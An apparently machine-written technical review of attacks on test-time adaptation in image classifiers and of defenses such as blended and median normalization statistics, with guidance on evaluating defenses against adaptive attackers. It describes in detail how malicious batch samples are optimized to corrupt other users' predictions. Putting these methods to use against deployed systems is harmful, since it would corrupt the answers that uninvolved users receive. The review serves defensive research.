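# Defenses for test-time adaptation against malicious inputs, and how they fare against attackers who know them

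## How malicious inputs can harm a model that adapts at test time

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a family of machine-learning methods that use the unlabeled inputs a trained model receives in use to change some of the model's internal numbers. These methods are meant to handle distribution shift, the gap between the data a model learned from and the data it receives later. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs makes many more mistakes on pictures taken in snow or through a dirty lens, and nobody can collect and label examples of every such condition in advance.

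Inputs change a model that adapts at test time, so anyone who can submit them can change the answers that other people receive. Researchers began publishing such attacks in 2023, nearly all on image classifiers. The defenses proposed since then make the normalization statistics harder to shift, keep suspicious inputs out of the adaptation, or limit how far the model's weights can drift. To judge these defenses, a reader needs to understand how adaptation works and what attackers exploit in it.

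### A frozen classifier and an adapting one

A conventional classifier's weights θ do not change after deployment, and its output for an image x is f(x; θ), regardless of which other images the server processes at the same time. An attacker can still craft an image that the classifier misclassifies, but this affects only the prediction for that image. To corrupt the prediction for someone else's image, the attacker would have to alter that image or tamper with the training data. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) stress in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that the attacker can do neither if the user keeps the image intact and the developer guards the training set.

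Deployed systems, however, process inputs in batches, because graphics processors work most efficiently on hundreds or thousands of examples at once. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) observes that a batch of unlabeled images gives some information about current conditions a few milliseconds before the predictions are due. A method that uses this information computes f(x; θ*(X)), where X is the whole batch and θ* stands for the adapted model. The prediction for one image therefore depends on every other image in the batch.

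### Recomputing the normalization statistics

Most of these methods work on a component called batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. An image network turns each picture into a stack of feature maps, or channels, and does so again at every layer. A batch normalization layer rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread:

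$$z'_{bchw} = \gamma_c \cdot \frac{z_{bchw} - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta_c$$

Here $z_{bchw}$ is the value for image b of the batch, in channel c, at row h and column w. Channel c has mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. During training, the network learns a scale $\gamma_c$ and a shift $\beta_c$ for each channel.

The source of the mean and variance matters for security. During training they come from the current batch, so the output for one example depends on the other examples in that batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output to depend only on the input once the network was in use, so they fixed both statistics at averages collected over the training data. This is still the usual practice.

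Nado and colleagues reversed it. Their method, which later papers call TeBN (test-time batch normalization), recomputes the statistics on each test batch:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{b,h,w} z_{bchw}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{b,h,w}\left(z_{bchw} - \mu_c\right)^2$$

with N the number of images in the batch and H and W the height and width of the feature map. This takes one changed line of code and no labels. It works because a corruption such as fog tends to push a channel's values in a similar direction across all images, and subtracting the batch's own mean removes the push. The gain can be large. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, tested a 26-layer network on heavily corrupted versions of small photographs. The frozen network got 40.8% of them wrong, and recomputed statistics brought this down to 17.3%. Nado and colleagues themselves reported weaker results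 under more natural kinds of shift and mixed ones for models with extra pre-training.

### Taking a gradient step on unlabeled inputs

*Tent* is also the name of the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, usually written TENT. It recomputes the statistics as TeBN does and then changes some of the weights as well. Since there are no labels to learn from, it uses the entropy of the model's own predictions. For an image to which the model assigns probability $p_k$ of belonging to class k, the entropy is

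$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

It is zero when all the probability sits on one class and reaches its maximum when the probability is spread evenly. Wang and colleagues observed that low-entropy predictions are more often correct, and took entropy as a stand-in for error. TENT averages the entropy over the batch, calls the result $L_{TTA}$, and takes one gradient step that lowers it:

$$\theta_A' = \theta_A - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{TTA}(X)}{\partial \theta_A}$$

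The adapted weights $\theta_A$ are only the scales $\gamma_c$ and shifts $\beta_c$, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. The learning rate is η. Adapting to a single image would not be useful, because the method could reach zero entropy by putting all the probability on the class the model already favors. Sharing the parameters across a batch guards against this.

TENT lowered the error on the same corrupted photographs further, to 14.3%. But a confident prediction can still be wrong, and the method can increase the error even without an attacker. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

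Pseudo-labeling, which is closely related to entropy minimization, treats the model's most probable class as the true label and runs an ordinary training step on it. If the prediction is wrong, the model trains on its own mistake, much as in TENT.

### Two ways in

The inputs an attacker crafts (malicious samples) can affect the model's predictions on everyone else's unaltered inputs (benign samples) in two ways.

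The first attack works through the statistics. In a simplified case, each of the n images contributes one value to a channel, and the attacker sets the values of m images to the benign mean plus some amount L. This moves the channel's mean by mL/n. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses this calculation to prove that even a single malicious sample can move a mean arbitrarily far, because the formula puts no bound on L. In a real network, the limited range of pixel values does bound L, so an attacker can't always produce the shift that the theorem allows.

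Even modest shifts can do harm. Suppose the benign values have mean 0 and variance 1, and that 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 have the value 10. The batch mean becomes 0.5 and the variance 5.7. Normalization then turns a benign value of 0.3 into about −0.08, when it would otherwise have left it unchanged. In many image networks the next operation replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes a weak signal from an image the attacker never touched. The distorted output then goes to the next layer, where normalization can distort it again.

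The attacker can also work out which way to push. Wu and colleagues do the calculation for a single linear layer. Write t for the target image's value, $x_i$ for one malicious image's value, σ for the batch's standard deviation and w for the weight on the normalized value. Differentiating the output with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{w}{n\sigma}\left[1 + \frac{(t-\mu)(x_i-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

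(The paper's appendix prints a minus sign inside the bracket, which appears to be a slip.) The factor 1/n means that one image counts for less in a larger batch, but m images together count for roughly m/n, so the attacker's share matters more than the batch size. When Wu and colleagues held the malicious share at 10% and varied the batch size from 10 to 200, their attack on TeBN succeeded in 55 to 61% of attempts on one benchmark.

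The second route is through the model's weights. TENT averages its loss over the batch, so malicious samples contribute to the gradient and change the scales and shifts applied to every later image. This works even when images don't share normalization statistics. Wu and colleagues showed this on Test-Time Training, an older method that adapts an image network by training it to predict how far an image has been rotated. Their network used group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image. When they put 40 upside-down images in a batch of 200, the error on benign samples rose from 14.5% to 25.4%.

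Damage from changed weights usually lasts longer than damage from distorted statistics. TeBN recomputes its statistics for each batch, so a distorted mean affects only the batch that produced it, although the distortion can persist in methods that keep a running average. Changed weights carry over to every later batch until something restores the old values. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, found that 10 poisoned samples were enough to cut the performance of a Test-Time Training model by 34.37%.

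The harm also depends on whether the model updates before or after it predicts. By default, TENT predicts first to save computation, so a poisoned update harms only later batches. Wu and colleagues' implementation updates first, which exposes the current batch to both routes.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues built the first widely used attack on these methods, the Distribution Invading Attack. They assumed a white-box attacker, such as a malicious insider, who can see the model's current weights and read but not alter the benign samples in the batch. The attacker adds a small number of images to the batch. These images don't have to resemble anything, because the attacker isn't trying to get them misclassified. In the main experiments, they could have any valid pixel values.

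Attackers can have different goals. A targeted attack makes the model assign a chosen wrong label to one chosen benign image. An indiscriminate attack raises the error on all the benign images. A stealthy targeted attack targets one image while keeping accuracy on the others close to normal.

Finding the right malicious images is an optimization problem with another one inside it. Split the model into the adapted weights $\theta_A$, the normalization statistics $\theta_S$ and everything that stays fixed, $\theta_F$. The attacker solves

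$$\min_{X_{mal}} \; L_{atk}\big(f(\cdot\,;\theta^*)\big)$$

subject to

$$X = X_{mal} \cup X_{ben}, \qquad \theta_S' = \{\mu(X), \sigma^2(X)\},$$

$$\theta_A^* = \arg\min_{\theta_A} L_{TTA}(X;\theta_A,\theta_S',\theta_F), \qquad \theta^* = \theta_A^* \cup \theta_S' \cup \theta_F .$$

In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the malicious images $X_{mal}$ so that the adapted model does what the attacker wants. In the inner problem, the defender's model adapts to the mixed batch, and the attacker has to anticipate this adaptation. For a targeted attack, $L_{atk}$ is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction on the target image and the chosen wrong label, so it falls as that label becomes more probable. For an indiscriminate attack, $L_{atk}$ is the negative of the usual loss on the benign images, so the attacker also needs their correct labels.

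Solving both levels is slow because every trial change to the malicious images requires a simulated weight update. Wu and colleagues therefore dropped the inner problem and attacked through the statistics alone, assuming $\theta_A^* \approx \theta_A$ because TTA methods normally take only one small step per batch. The shortcut's success rates mostly differed from the full version's by less than one percentage point, and the full version took about ten times as long. With the shortcut, the attacker also doesn't need to know which TTA method is running, since nearly all of them recompute the statistics in the same way.

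What remains is projected gradient descent, the standard procedure for crafting adversarial images. It repeats a short loop, 500 times in these experiments:

1. Combine the current malicious images with the benign ones into a full batch.
2. Run the batch through the network, recomputing the mean and variance at every normalization layer.
3. Evaluate $L_{atk}$ on the benign target, or on all the benign images.
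4. Differentiate the loss with respect to the malicious pixels, and move each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Clip the pixels back into the valid range, or into a narrower band around the original image if the attacker wants the change to stay invisible.

The gradient in step 4 exists only because the statistics are shared. If they were frozen, the target's loss would not depend on the malicious pixels, so the loop would have no gradient to follow.

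### Benchmarks, measures and the 2023 results

The standard test sets are CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. They contain the test images of three collections, with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, altered by 15 kinds of artificial corruption (such as noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression) at five levels of severity. Wu and colleagues used level 3 and split the images into batches of 200, which gave 750 batches for each CIFAR set and 375 for ImageNet-C, and they counted each batch as one attempt.

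Studies of these attacks commonly report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, which in a targeted attack is to make the model give a chosen image a chosen label. The error on benign samples is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong, and it is the natural measure for indiscriminate attacks. The two are not interchangeable, because a targeted attack can succeed nearly every time and hardly change the error on benign samples.

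These are the targeted success rates that Wu and colleagues reported for undefended models:

| Benchmark | Malicious samples out of 200 | TeBN | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

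The attack was tested against six methods, four of them based on pseudo-labels. With 40 malicious samples on CIFAR-10-C, its success rate ranged from 82.9 to 92.8%, depending on the method. On ImageNet-C, 10 samples achieved at least 92.8% against every method. TeBN was usually the easiest to attack, which makes sense because the attacker had optimized against the statistics and ignored the weight update. The update hindered the attack slightly but gave little protection. Even with five gradient steps per batch, 10 malicious samples succeeded against TENT on ImageNet-C 93.6% of the time.

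Attacks also succeeded more often on images that were already hard to classify, since predictions made with a wide margin are harder to change. Against TeBN on CIFAR-10-C, 20 malicious samples succeeded in 76% of attempts under impulse noise but in only 38% under a change of brightness, the corruption that harms accuracy least.

Indiscriminate attacks did broader damage. With 40 malicious samples, TeBN's error on benign CIFAR-10-C images rose from 10.7% to 28.0%. On ImageNet-C, 20 samples raised it from 47.8% to 79.0%. Whether such an attack cancels the benefit of adapting depends on the conditions. When Park and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, TeBN's error rose from 14.9% to 31.0%. That is still below the 40.8% that Wang and colleagues measured for a frozen network of the same depth, though the two groups did not test the same trained model. An operator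 who cares only about average accuracy could still do better by adapting under this attack, but that would not help a person whose image is the target of a targeted attack.

The attack can also be inconspicuous. In the stealthy version, 40 malicious samples kept the success rate above 75% on CIFAR-10-C while lowering accuracy on the other benign images by about two percentage points. The attacker needed more malicious images when each pixel could change by at most 8/255, a limit that leaves them almost indistinguishable from the originals. On ImageNet-C, 32 in a batch of 200 brought the success rate close to 100%. The same paper proposed defenses, chiefly mixing trusted training statistics back into the normalization.

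### Attackers who know less

These numbers assume that the attacker can see the model's current weights and other customers' images, which real attackers rarely can when the model is remote. Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who had the weights but not the images, replacing the benign images in the attacker's calculation with random training images carrying similar noise. With 5 malicious samples in the batch, success fell from 92% to 64% against TeBN and from 92% to 52% against TENT. With 10, it stayed at 100% against TeBN and fell only to 92% against TENT. Scattering the malicious images across randomly composed batches, so that the attacker could not tell which batch would hold the target, made little further difference. The test covered only the Gaussian-noise part of ImageNet-C, which at 200 images per batch amounts to 25 attempts, so a gap of a few points means little.

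Park and colleagues also tested an attacker who couldn't see the model's current weights and crafted the malicious samples on its starting weights instead. With 40 malicious samples, the attack's success rate against TENT on CIFAR-10-C was 72.4% with access to the current weights and 53.7% without it.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) made this objection most forcefully in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*. They argued that an attacker who can see the benign images may be tailoring the malicious ones to the statistics of that batch, which reveals little about whether the adaptation itself can be corrupted. Their grey-box attacker knows the architecture and starting weights but cannot see the current weights or anyone else's inputs. Under these restrictions, the Distribution Invading Attack lost most of its effect. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, it raised TENT's error only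 from 19.7% to 26.0%.

Su and colleagues then designed an attack for the harder setting. The attacker trains a surrogate model, a local stand-in for the real one, to reproduce the service's answers to the attacker's own queries. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to craft images that push the model to spread its probability evenly over all the wrong classes. These high-entropy inputs produce large updates in a method that minimizes entropy. A second term in the loss keeps the internal features of the malicious images close to those of ordinary ones, so that the harm carries over to images the attacker has never seen. The attack raised TENT's error from 19.7% to 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for the frozen model. The weaker attacker thus did more harm to TENT than the stronger one, in a test where the changed weights carried over from batch to batch. The same attack barely changed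 the error of several methods with built-in safeguards, and Su and colleagues concluded that TTA as a whole is more robust than the 2023 work had suggested.

More recent work shows that an attacker with limited access can target images more precisely. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) assume that the attacker uses a shared service and has the publicly released starting weights, but cannot see the adapted weights or other users' inputs and does not know which TTA method is running. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a patch stuck on an object that a victim's camera will photograph, and submits malicious samples that make the model assign a chosen label to any image containing it. Under TENT on CIFAR-10-C, this worked on 89.6% of images with a wave-pattern trigger and 79.3% of those with a patch, compared with less than 3% without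 the attack. The setting is easier in one respect than that of Wu and colleagues (2023), who left their target images untouched, because here the victim's image must contain the trigger. The attacker's samples must also be in the same batch as the victim's. Images without the trigger still received nearly the usual mix of labels, so an operator who has no true labels and monitors only how often each class is predicted would see little sign of the attack.

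## What it means to test a defense against an attacker who knows it

Most of the attacks described so far target undefended adaptation methods. The easiest way to test a defense is to rerun an old attack and see how much less damage it does. This shows how the defense performs against an attacker who doesn't know about it. An attacker who does know can change the attack to get around the defense, so a fair test needs an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defense and aims at its weakest part. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat testing with adaptive attacks as the most important part of any paper that proposes a defense, and they consider tests against an unaware attacker to be of very limited use.

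One successful attack is enough to refute a defense, but a defense that withstands one attack may still fail against another. The accuracy a model keeps under a given attack is therefore an upper bound on its real robustness, and a better attack could lower that bound.

### Seeing the weights and aiming at the defense

"White-box" describes what an attacker can see, while "adaptive" describes what the attacker does with that knowledge, and an attack can be either one without the other. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses a defense called runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), which retrains a classifier each time it receives an image, using the most similar images from a stored set of adversarial examples. In one test by RMC's developers, the attacker could see the network as it stood after the previous image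 and crafted the next image against it. This attacker had recent weights but did not account for RMC retraining the network again before classifying the new image.

Chen and colleagues tested RMC against an attacker who could not see the network's current state but knew the retraining procedure and simulated it while crafting the images. RMC classified 8.0% of the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 94.2% under a standard attack that ignored the retraining.

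### Gradient masking

Gradient masking disrupts an attacker's gradient search without removing the images that the search was meant to find. Suppose a server rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero and the search makes no progress. Images that cross a rounding threshold and fool the classifier still exist, but the attacker can't find them by following the gradient.

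Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced masked gradients to three causes. A step like rounding can make the gradient zero or meaningless. Random choices inside the defense can change the gradient on every run. Long chains of computation, such as an optimization loop that cleans up the image, can make it vanish or explode. They examined nine defenses, presented at a leading 2018 conference, whose developers had argued that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were adversarial training, which trains a network to classify adversarial images correctly, and a variant of it. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of the brightness range.

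The standard answer to an awkward step is to swap in a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. If g is the awkward step, f is the classifier and g(x) stays close to x, as it does with rounding, the attacker can pretend that g has a derivative of 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

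The attacker passes the image through the real defense, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and applies that gradient to the original pixels. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds. When g changes the input more drastically, the attacker looks for another smooth function that resembles it. Athalye and colleagues used this substitute only to compute the gradient and kept g itself in the forward calculation. When they used the substitute in the forward calculation too, the attack became much weaker or failed.

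For random defenses, the answer is to average. Write $f_r$ for the classifier when the defense has drawn the random choices r. The attacker draws n sets of choices and uses the mean gradient:

$$\frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x) + \nabla_x f_{r_2}(x) + \cdots + \nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n}$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT) finds images that work against most of the versions of the model that the defense might produce. A defense with an enormous number of possible random states isn't necessarily harder to attack. Carlini and colleagues note that an image that fools a moderate number of versions often fools the rest. They suggest first fixing the randomness at one value. If the attack fails even then, the attack itself is probably faulty.

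Both problems, zero gradients and randomness, arise in defenses for test-time adaptation. A median has a nonzero derivative only with respect to the middle value, so most malicious pixels get no gradient from it. A filter with a hard cutoff either admits an image or rejects it, and a small change to the pixels usually doesn't alter the outcome. If a defense resets weights at random, the attacker needs to average over the possible resets.

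Knowing these techniques does not guarantee a good test. By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defenses they chose from major conferences, though almost all had been through such an evaluation. Most added no robustness. The attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the defenses' developers had tried. Developers often made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense without working out how their own defense differed.

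Tramèr and colleagues found that a complicated defense often depends on one or two components, so an attacker can concentrate on those. They also found tests in which the attacker was optimizing the wrong quantity, so that even a perfect optimum would not have fooled the model. Against defenses that try to detect adversarial images, they often chose an ordinary image from another class and adjusted the attacked image until its internal features matched those of the ordinary one. No single method worked on all thirteen defenses, and they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. Re-tests of published defenses for language models in 2025 and 2026 similarly found that attacks tailored to each defense got past most of them.

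### Re-tests of defenses that compute at test time

A defense that retrains or optimizes something on each input is especially hard to test, because the model the attacker studies is not the one that makes the prediction. Researchers re-tested a number of these defenses in 2021 and 2022, and the results show how easily a test can go wrong when the model adapts. They don't measure harm to other people's inputs, because the defenses were meant for the older problem, in which the attacker alters the image it wants misclassified.

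Chen and colleagues write the attacker's problem roughly as

$$\max_{X'} \; L\big(\Gamma(X'),\, X'\big)$$

where X' is the altered batch, Γ is the defender's adaptation procedure and L is the adapted model's loss. The batch appears twice because the defender learns from it before classifying it. An obvious approach is to attack the current model, let the defense adapt to the result, attack the new model, and so on. This worked poorly on some defenses, since a batch that fools the old model may not fool the model that the batch itself produces. Chen and colleagues' answer was the Greedy Model Space Attack:

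1. Start with the original model as the only member of a collection.
2. Craft a batch that fools all the models in the collection.
3. Run the defense on that batch and add the adapted model to the collection.
4. Repeat, and keep whichever batch did the most damage to the model adapted to it.

Attacking the extra models as well can lower accuracy much further. Chen and colleagues built an experimental defense that trains a new network for every batch, using a technique meant to narrow the gap between training and test data. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.0% when they attacked only the latest model each time, but 5.5% when they attacked the whole collection of models.

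Chen and colleagues also tested DENT, a defense by several of the researchers behind TENT. It minimizes entropy as TENT does, but starts again from the original model for each batch. Its developers had tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for frozen classifiers, and it appeared to raise the accuracy of seven adversarially trained networks under attack from 40–58% to 63–80%. Under Chen and colleagues' strongest attacks, DENT improved accuracy by less than three percentage points on each network. Images crafted on the frozen network worked about as well as those made with the greedy method, provided that the attacker optimized them to cause confident mistakes. Combining RMC with an adversarially trained network lowered accuracy from 44.3% for the network alone to 39.6%.

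Chen and colleagues found one defense that did help. They retrained a network adversarially from scratch on each new batch, making random choices after the attacker had submitted the batch. To test this, they attacked ten such networks at once and ran the resulting images on an eleventh. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.1%, compared with 45.3% for ordinary adversarial training. Training a network for every batch would take far too much computation for most services, but the result suggests that fresh randomness can protect a model even when the attacker knows how the defender uses it.

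*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) is a broader study, covering nine defenses that either adapt the model or try to clean the image before classifying it. All nine were weaker than their developers had reported, and four lost more than half of their reported accuracy under attack. Five started from a network that was already robust, and none of these five improved on it. The defenses also made each prediction take 2 to 518 times as long.

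One of the nine defenses is a particularly clear case of gradient masking. It nudges each image to make the classifier more confident in whatever class it already favors. This almost never changes the decision, so it can rarely correct a mistake, but it flattens the loss that gradient attacks rely on. Its developers reported 79.2% accuracy under attack. Using an attack that relies only on the predicted label, Croce and colleagues measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defense.

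In other cases the fault lay in the testing software. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model it is attacking. A tester who crafts images on a robust frozen network and then tries them on the defended one is therefore mostly submitting unaltered images. One defense scored 60.9% accuracy when tested this way. When Croce and colleagues instead submitted the strongest alteration of every image, whether or not it had fooled the frozen network, accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the network without the defense.

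Two of the original papers each tested an adaptive attack that did less damage than the plain attack. This was a warning that the adaptive attacks were badly built, because an attacker who knows the defense can always use the plain attack instead. Croce and colleagues built better adaptive attacks and found that both defenses had made the underlying network less robust. Robustness fell from 59.4% to 58.4% in one case and from 49.3% to 43.8% in the other.

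### What the attacker can see and do

An attack on test-time adaptation involves more assumptions than an attack on a frozen classifier, because other people's inputs and the order of events also matter. The four main attacks assume different things:

| Attack | Current weights | Benign samples | True labels of benign samples | Malicious share | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Visible | Readable | Needed for indiscriminate and stealthy attacks | 2.5 to 20% of a 200-image batch in the main tests | During adaptation, one batch at a time |
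| Cong and colleagues | Hidden; attacker uses a surrogate | Hidden | Hidden | 10 samples, or 10% of the inputs | Accounts differ |
| Su and colleagues | Hidden; attacker trains a surrogate on the service's answers | Hidden | Hidden | Part of the stream, with every query counted | During adaptation |
| Rifat and colleagues | Visible in the main tests | Readable | Hidden | 20% of a 200-image batch in the main tests | During adaptation, one batch at a time |

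The last row refers to *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025). Su and colleagues class the attack in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* as one that injects all its poisoned data before adaptation starts, while Rifat and colleagues describe it as mixing malicious samples into consecutive batches. According to Rifat and colleagues, the attack also requires some access to the original training data. The attack in *R.I.P* (2024) is even less demanding, since it assumes no access to weights, benign samples or training data. It also has a more modest goal, which is to make the adapting model collapse without choosing which inputs the model gets wrong.

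Su and colleagues use differences like these to argue that earlier work overstated the danger. They object to the assumption that attackers can see the current weights and other customers' inputs. They also point out that sending thousands of near-identical queries may set off an alarm, so a realistic test should count every query against the attacker's budget. Repeated queries are also less informative than they are for a frozen classifier, since each one can change the model the attacker is trying to measure. Nor can an attacker expect to fill the whole stream or submit everything before anyone else arrives.

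These reasons justify limiting what the attacker can see and send, but not assuming that the attacker doesn't know the defense. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should remain secure even if everything about its design is public, to black-box attackers too. A developer may keep a small secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random choices made anew for each prediction meet both conditions.

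Keeping an adapting model's current weights secret is a less certain defense. Su and colleagues found that a surrogate model trained only on the answers to the attacker's own queries was about as useful for crafting attacks as the real weights. When Rifat and colleagues gave their attacker the original weights instead of the current ones, the attack's effect fell by only about two percentage points. In contrast, Park and colleagues saw the success rate of a targeted attack on TENT drop by almost 19 points. Hiding the weights may therefore protect a single targeted image better than it protects average accuracy, but these groups used different attacks and nobody has tested this difference directly.

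Restricting an attacker can also make a system look safer than it is if the tester doesn't redesign the attack. Rifat and colleagues took away the true labels of the benign images, which even a malicious insider would not normally have, and let Wu and colleagues' attack use the model's own predictions instead. TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C rose only from 19.7% to 20.7%, compared with 33.6% when the attack had the labels. But the Feature Collapse Attack, which Rifat and colleagues designed to work without labels, raised the error to 38.0%. The earlier increase was small because the attack's objective was badly chosen, not because TENT was robust. Su and colleagues had seen the same effect when their redesigned attack harmed TENT far more than the older attack did under the same restrictions.

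Wu and colleagues' attack has a related limitation. It takes no account of the victim's adaptation method, so a defense that survives it has only survived an attack that wasn't designed to beat it. They recognized this when they tested their own defenses. Because their attack works only through the statistics, they ran most of these tests on TeBN and warned that methods that also update the weights could appear safer than they are.

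Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack should stay within the limits a defense claims to cover. If a developer promises protection when up to 10% of a batch is malicious, an attack that uses 40% may show that the promise is too modest to be useful, but it doesn't break the defense.

### Checking a published test

A reader can check most published tests of these defenses with a few questions:

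- **Whole defense:** Did the attacker's calculation include the defense itself, with a substitute for any step that lacks a useful gradient and an average over any random choices?
- **Adaptive against plain:** Did the adaptive attack do at least as much damage as the plain one? If it did less, the test says little about the defense.
- **Expected order:** Did attacks with many steps beat attacks with one, and did more malicious samples or larger pixel changes do more harm? If not, the gradients may be masked.
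- **Route:** Did the attack go through the part that the defense leaves open? A test through the statistics says little about a defense's effect on poisoned weights, and a test on a single batch can miss damage that builds up over many.
- **Baseline:** How did the defended model compare with the same model frozen, both under attack and without one?

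## Robust normalization statistics: trusted training values and medians

An attack through the statistics works because the batch mean and variance are computed from everyone's inputs, including the attacker's. An operator can weaken the attack by mixing in statistics from the training data, which the attacker didn't influence, or by replacing the average with an estimate that a minority of extreme values can't shift much. Wu and colleagues tested the first defense in the same paper as their attack, and Park and colleagues used the second in median batch normalization (MedBN). Both defenses keep TENT's gradient step, so malicious samples can still influence the model through its weight updates.

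### Blending with training statistics

Wu and colleagues blend each channel's stored training statistics with those of the test batch:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\,\mu_{\text{train}} + (1-\tau)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\,\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + (1-\tau)\,\sigma^2_{\text{batch}}$$

With τ = 0 this is TeBN. With τ = 1 the network uses training statistics alone, as a frozen network does. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two ends, but the formula, the derivation in the appendix and the accuracy figures all agree with this reading.)

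Earlier researchers had used the same blend to steady the statistics of small batches. It helps against an attacker because it scales down whatever the malicious samples do. If m malicious samples in a batch of n move the batch mean by mL/n, they move the blended mean by only (1−τ)mL/n. The attacker's gradient shrinks too. For a single linear layer, with t again standing for the target image's value and w for the weight, it becomes

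$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{w(1-\tau)}{n\bar\sigma}\left[1 + \frac{(t-\bar\mu)(x_i-\mu_{\text{batch}})}{\bar\sigma^2}\right].$$

At τ = 1 the gradient is zero, as in a frozen network. At any lower value the attacker can compensate. With τ = 0.6, for example, moving the blended mean by a given amount takes 2.5 times as many malicious samples, or values 2.5 times as extreme. In principle, a single sample can still move the blended mean by any amount.

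The drawback is that training statistics describe the wrong conditions, which is the reason for adapting in the first place. Let Δ be the gap between the training mean and the true mean of the benign inputs. An attacker who pushes in the direction of that gap leaves the blended mean off by

$$\tau\,|\Delta| + (1-\tau)\,\frac{m}{n}L .$$

Blending training and test-batch statistics is a hedge for an operator who knows neither error term, since one who knew both would use whichever source had the smaller error. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) calculates how much weight to give the test batch relative to the training data by balancing bias, variance and skewness, but it addresses distribution shift and does not account for attackers.

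Wu and colleagues tested on corruptions of medium severity and found that a moderate blend of training and batch statistics did not reduce accuracy. On ImageNet-C, their 50-layer network classified 52.2% of images correctly with batch statistics alone and 53.3% with τ = 0.6, the value they chose. Accuracy fell to 49.2% at τ = 0.9 and to 39.8% with training statistics alone.

They also looked for the layers the attack affects most. For each of the 53 normalization layers, they compared the statistics of attacked and unattacked batches by measuring how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. This distance stayed small through most of the network and jumped in the last few layers, most of all in layer 52. So they tried a variant that blends training and test statistics in most layers but uses only training statistics in the last few. With τ = 0.6, switching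 the last 8 layers to training statistics lowered ImageNet-C accuracy from 53.3% to 52.5%. Switching 16 lowered it to 51.2%, and switching 32 to 46.2%.

On ImageNet-C, every targeted attack on an undefended network succeeded with 20 malicious samples in a batch of 200. Blending and the layer-wise choice together roughly halved that success rate. With 40 malicious samples, they lowered the rate by only about 20 percentage points, so about four attacks in five still succeeded. On the CIFAR sets, also with 40 malicious samples, blending lowered the success rate by about 30 points and the layer-wise choice lowered it by another 15.

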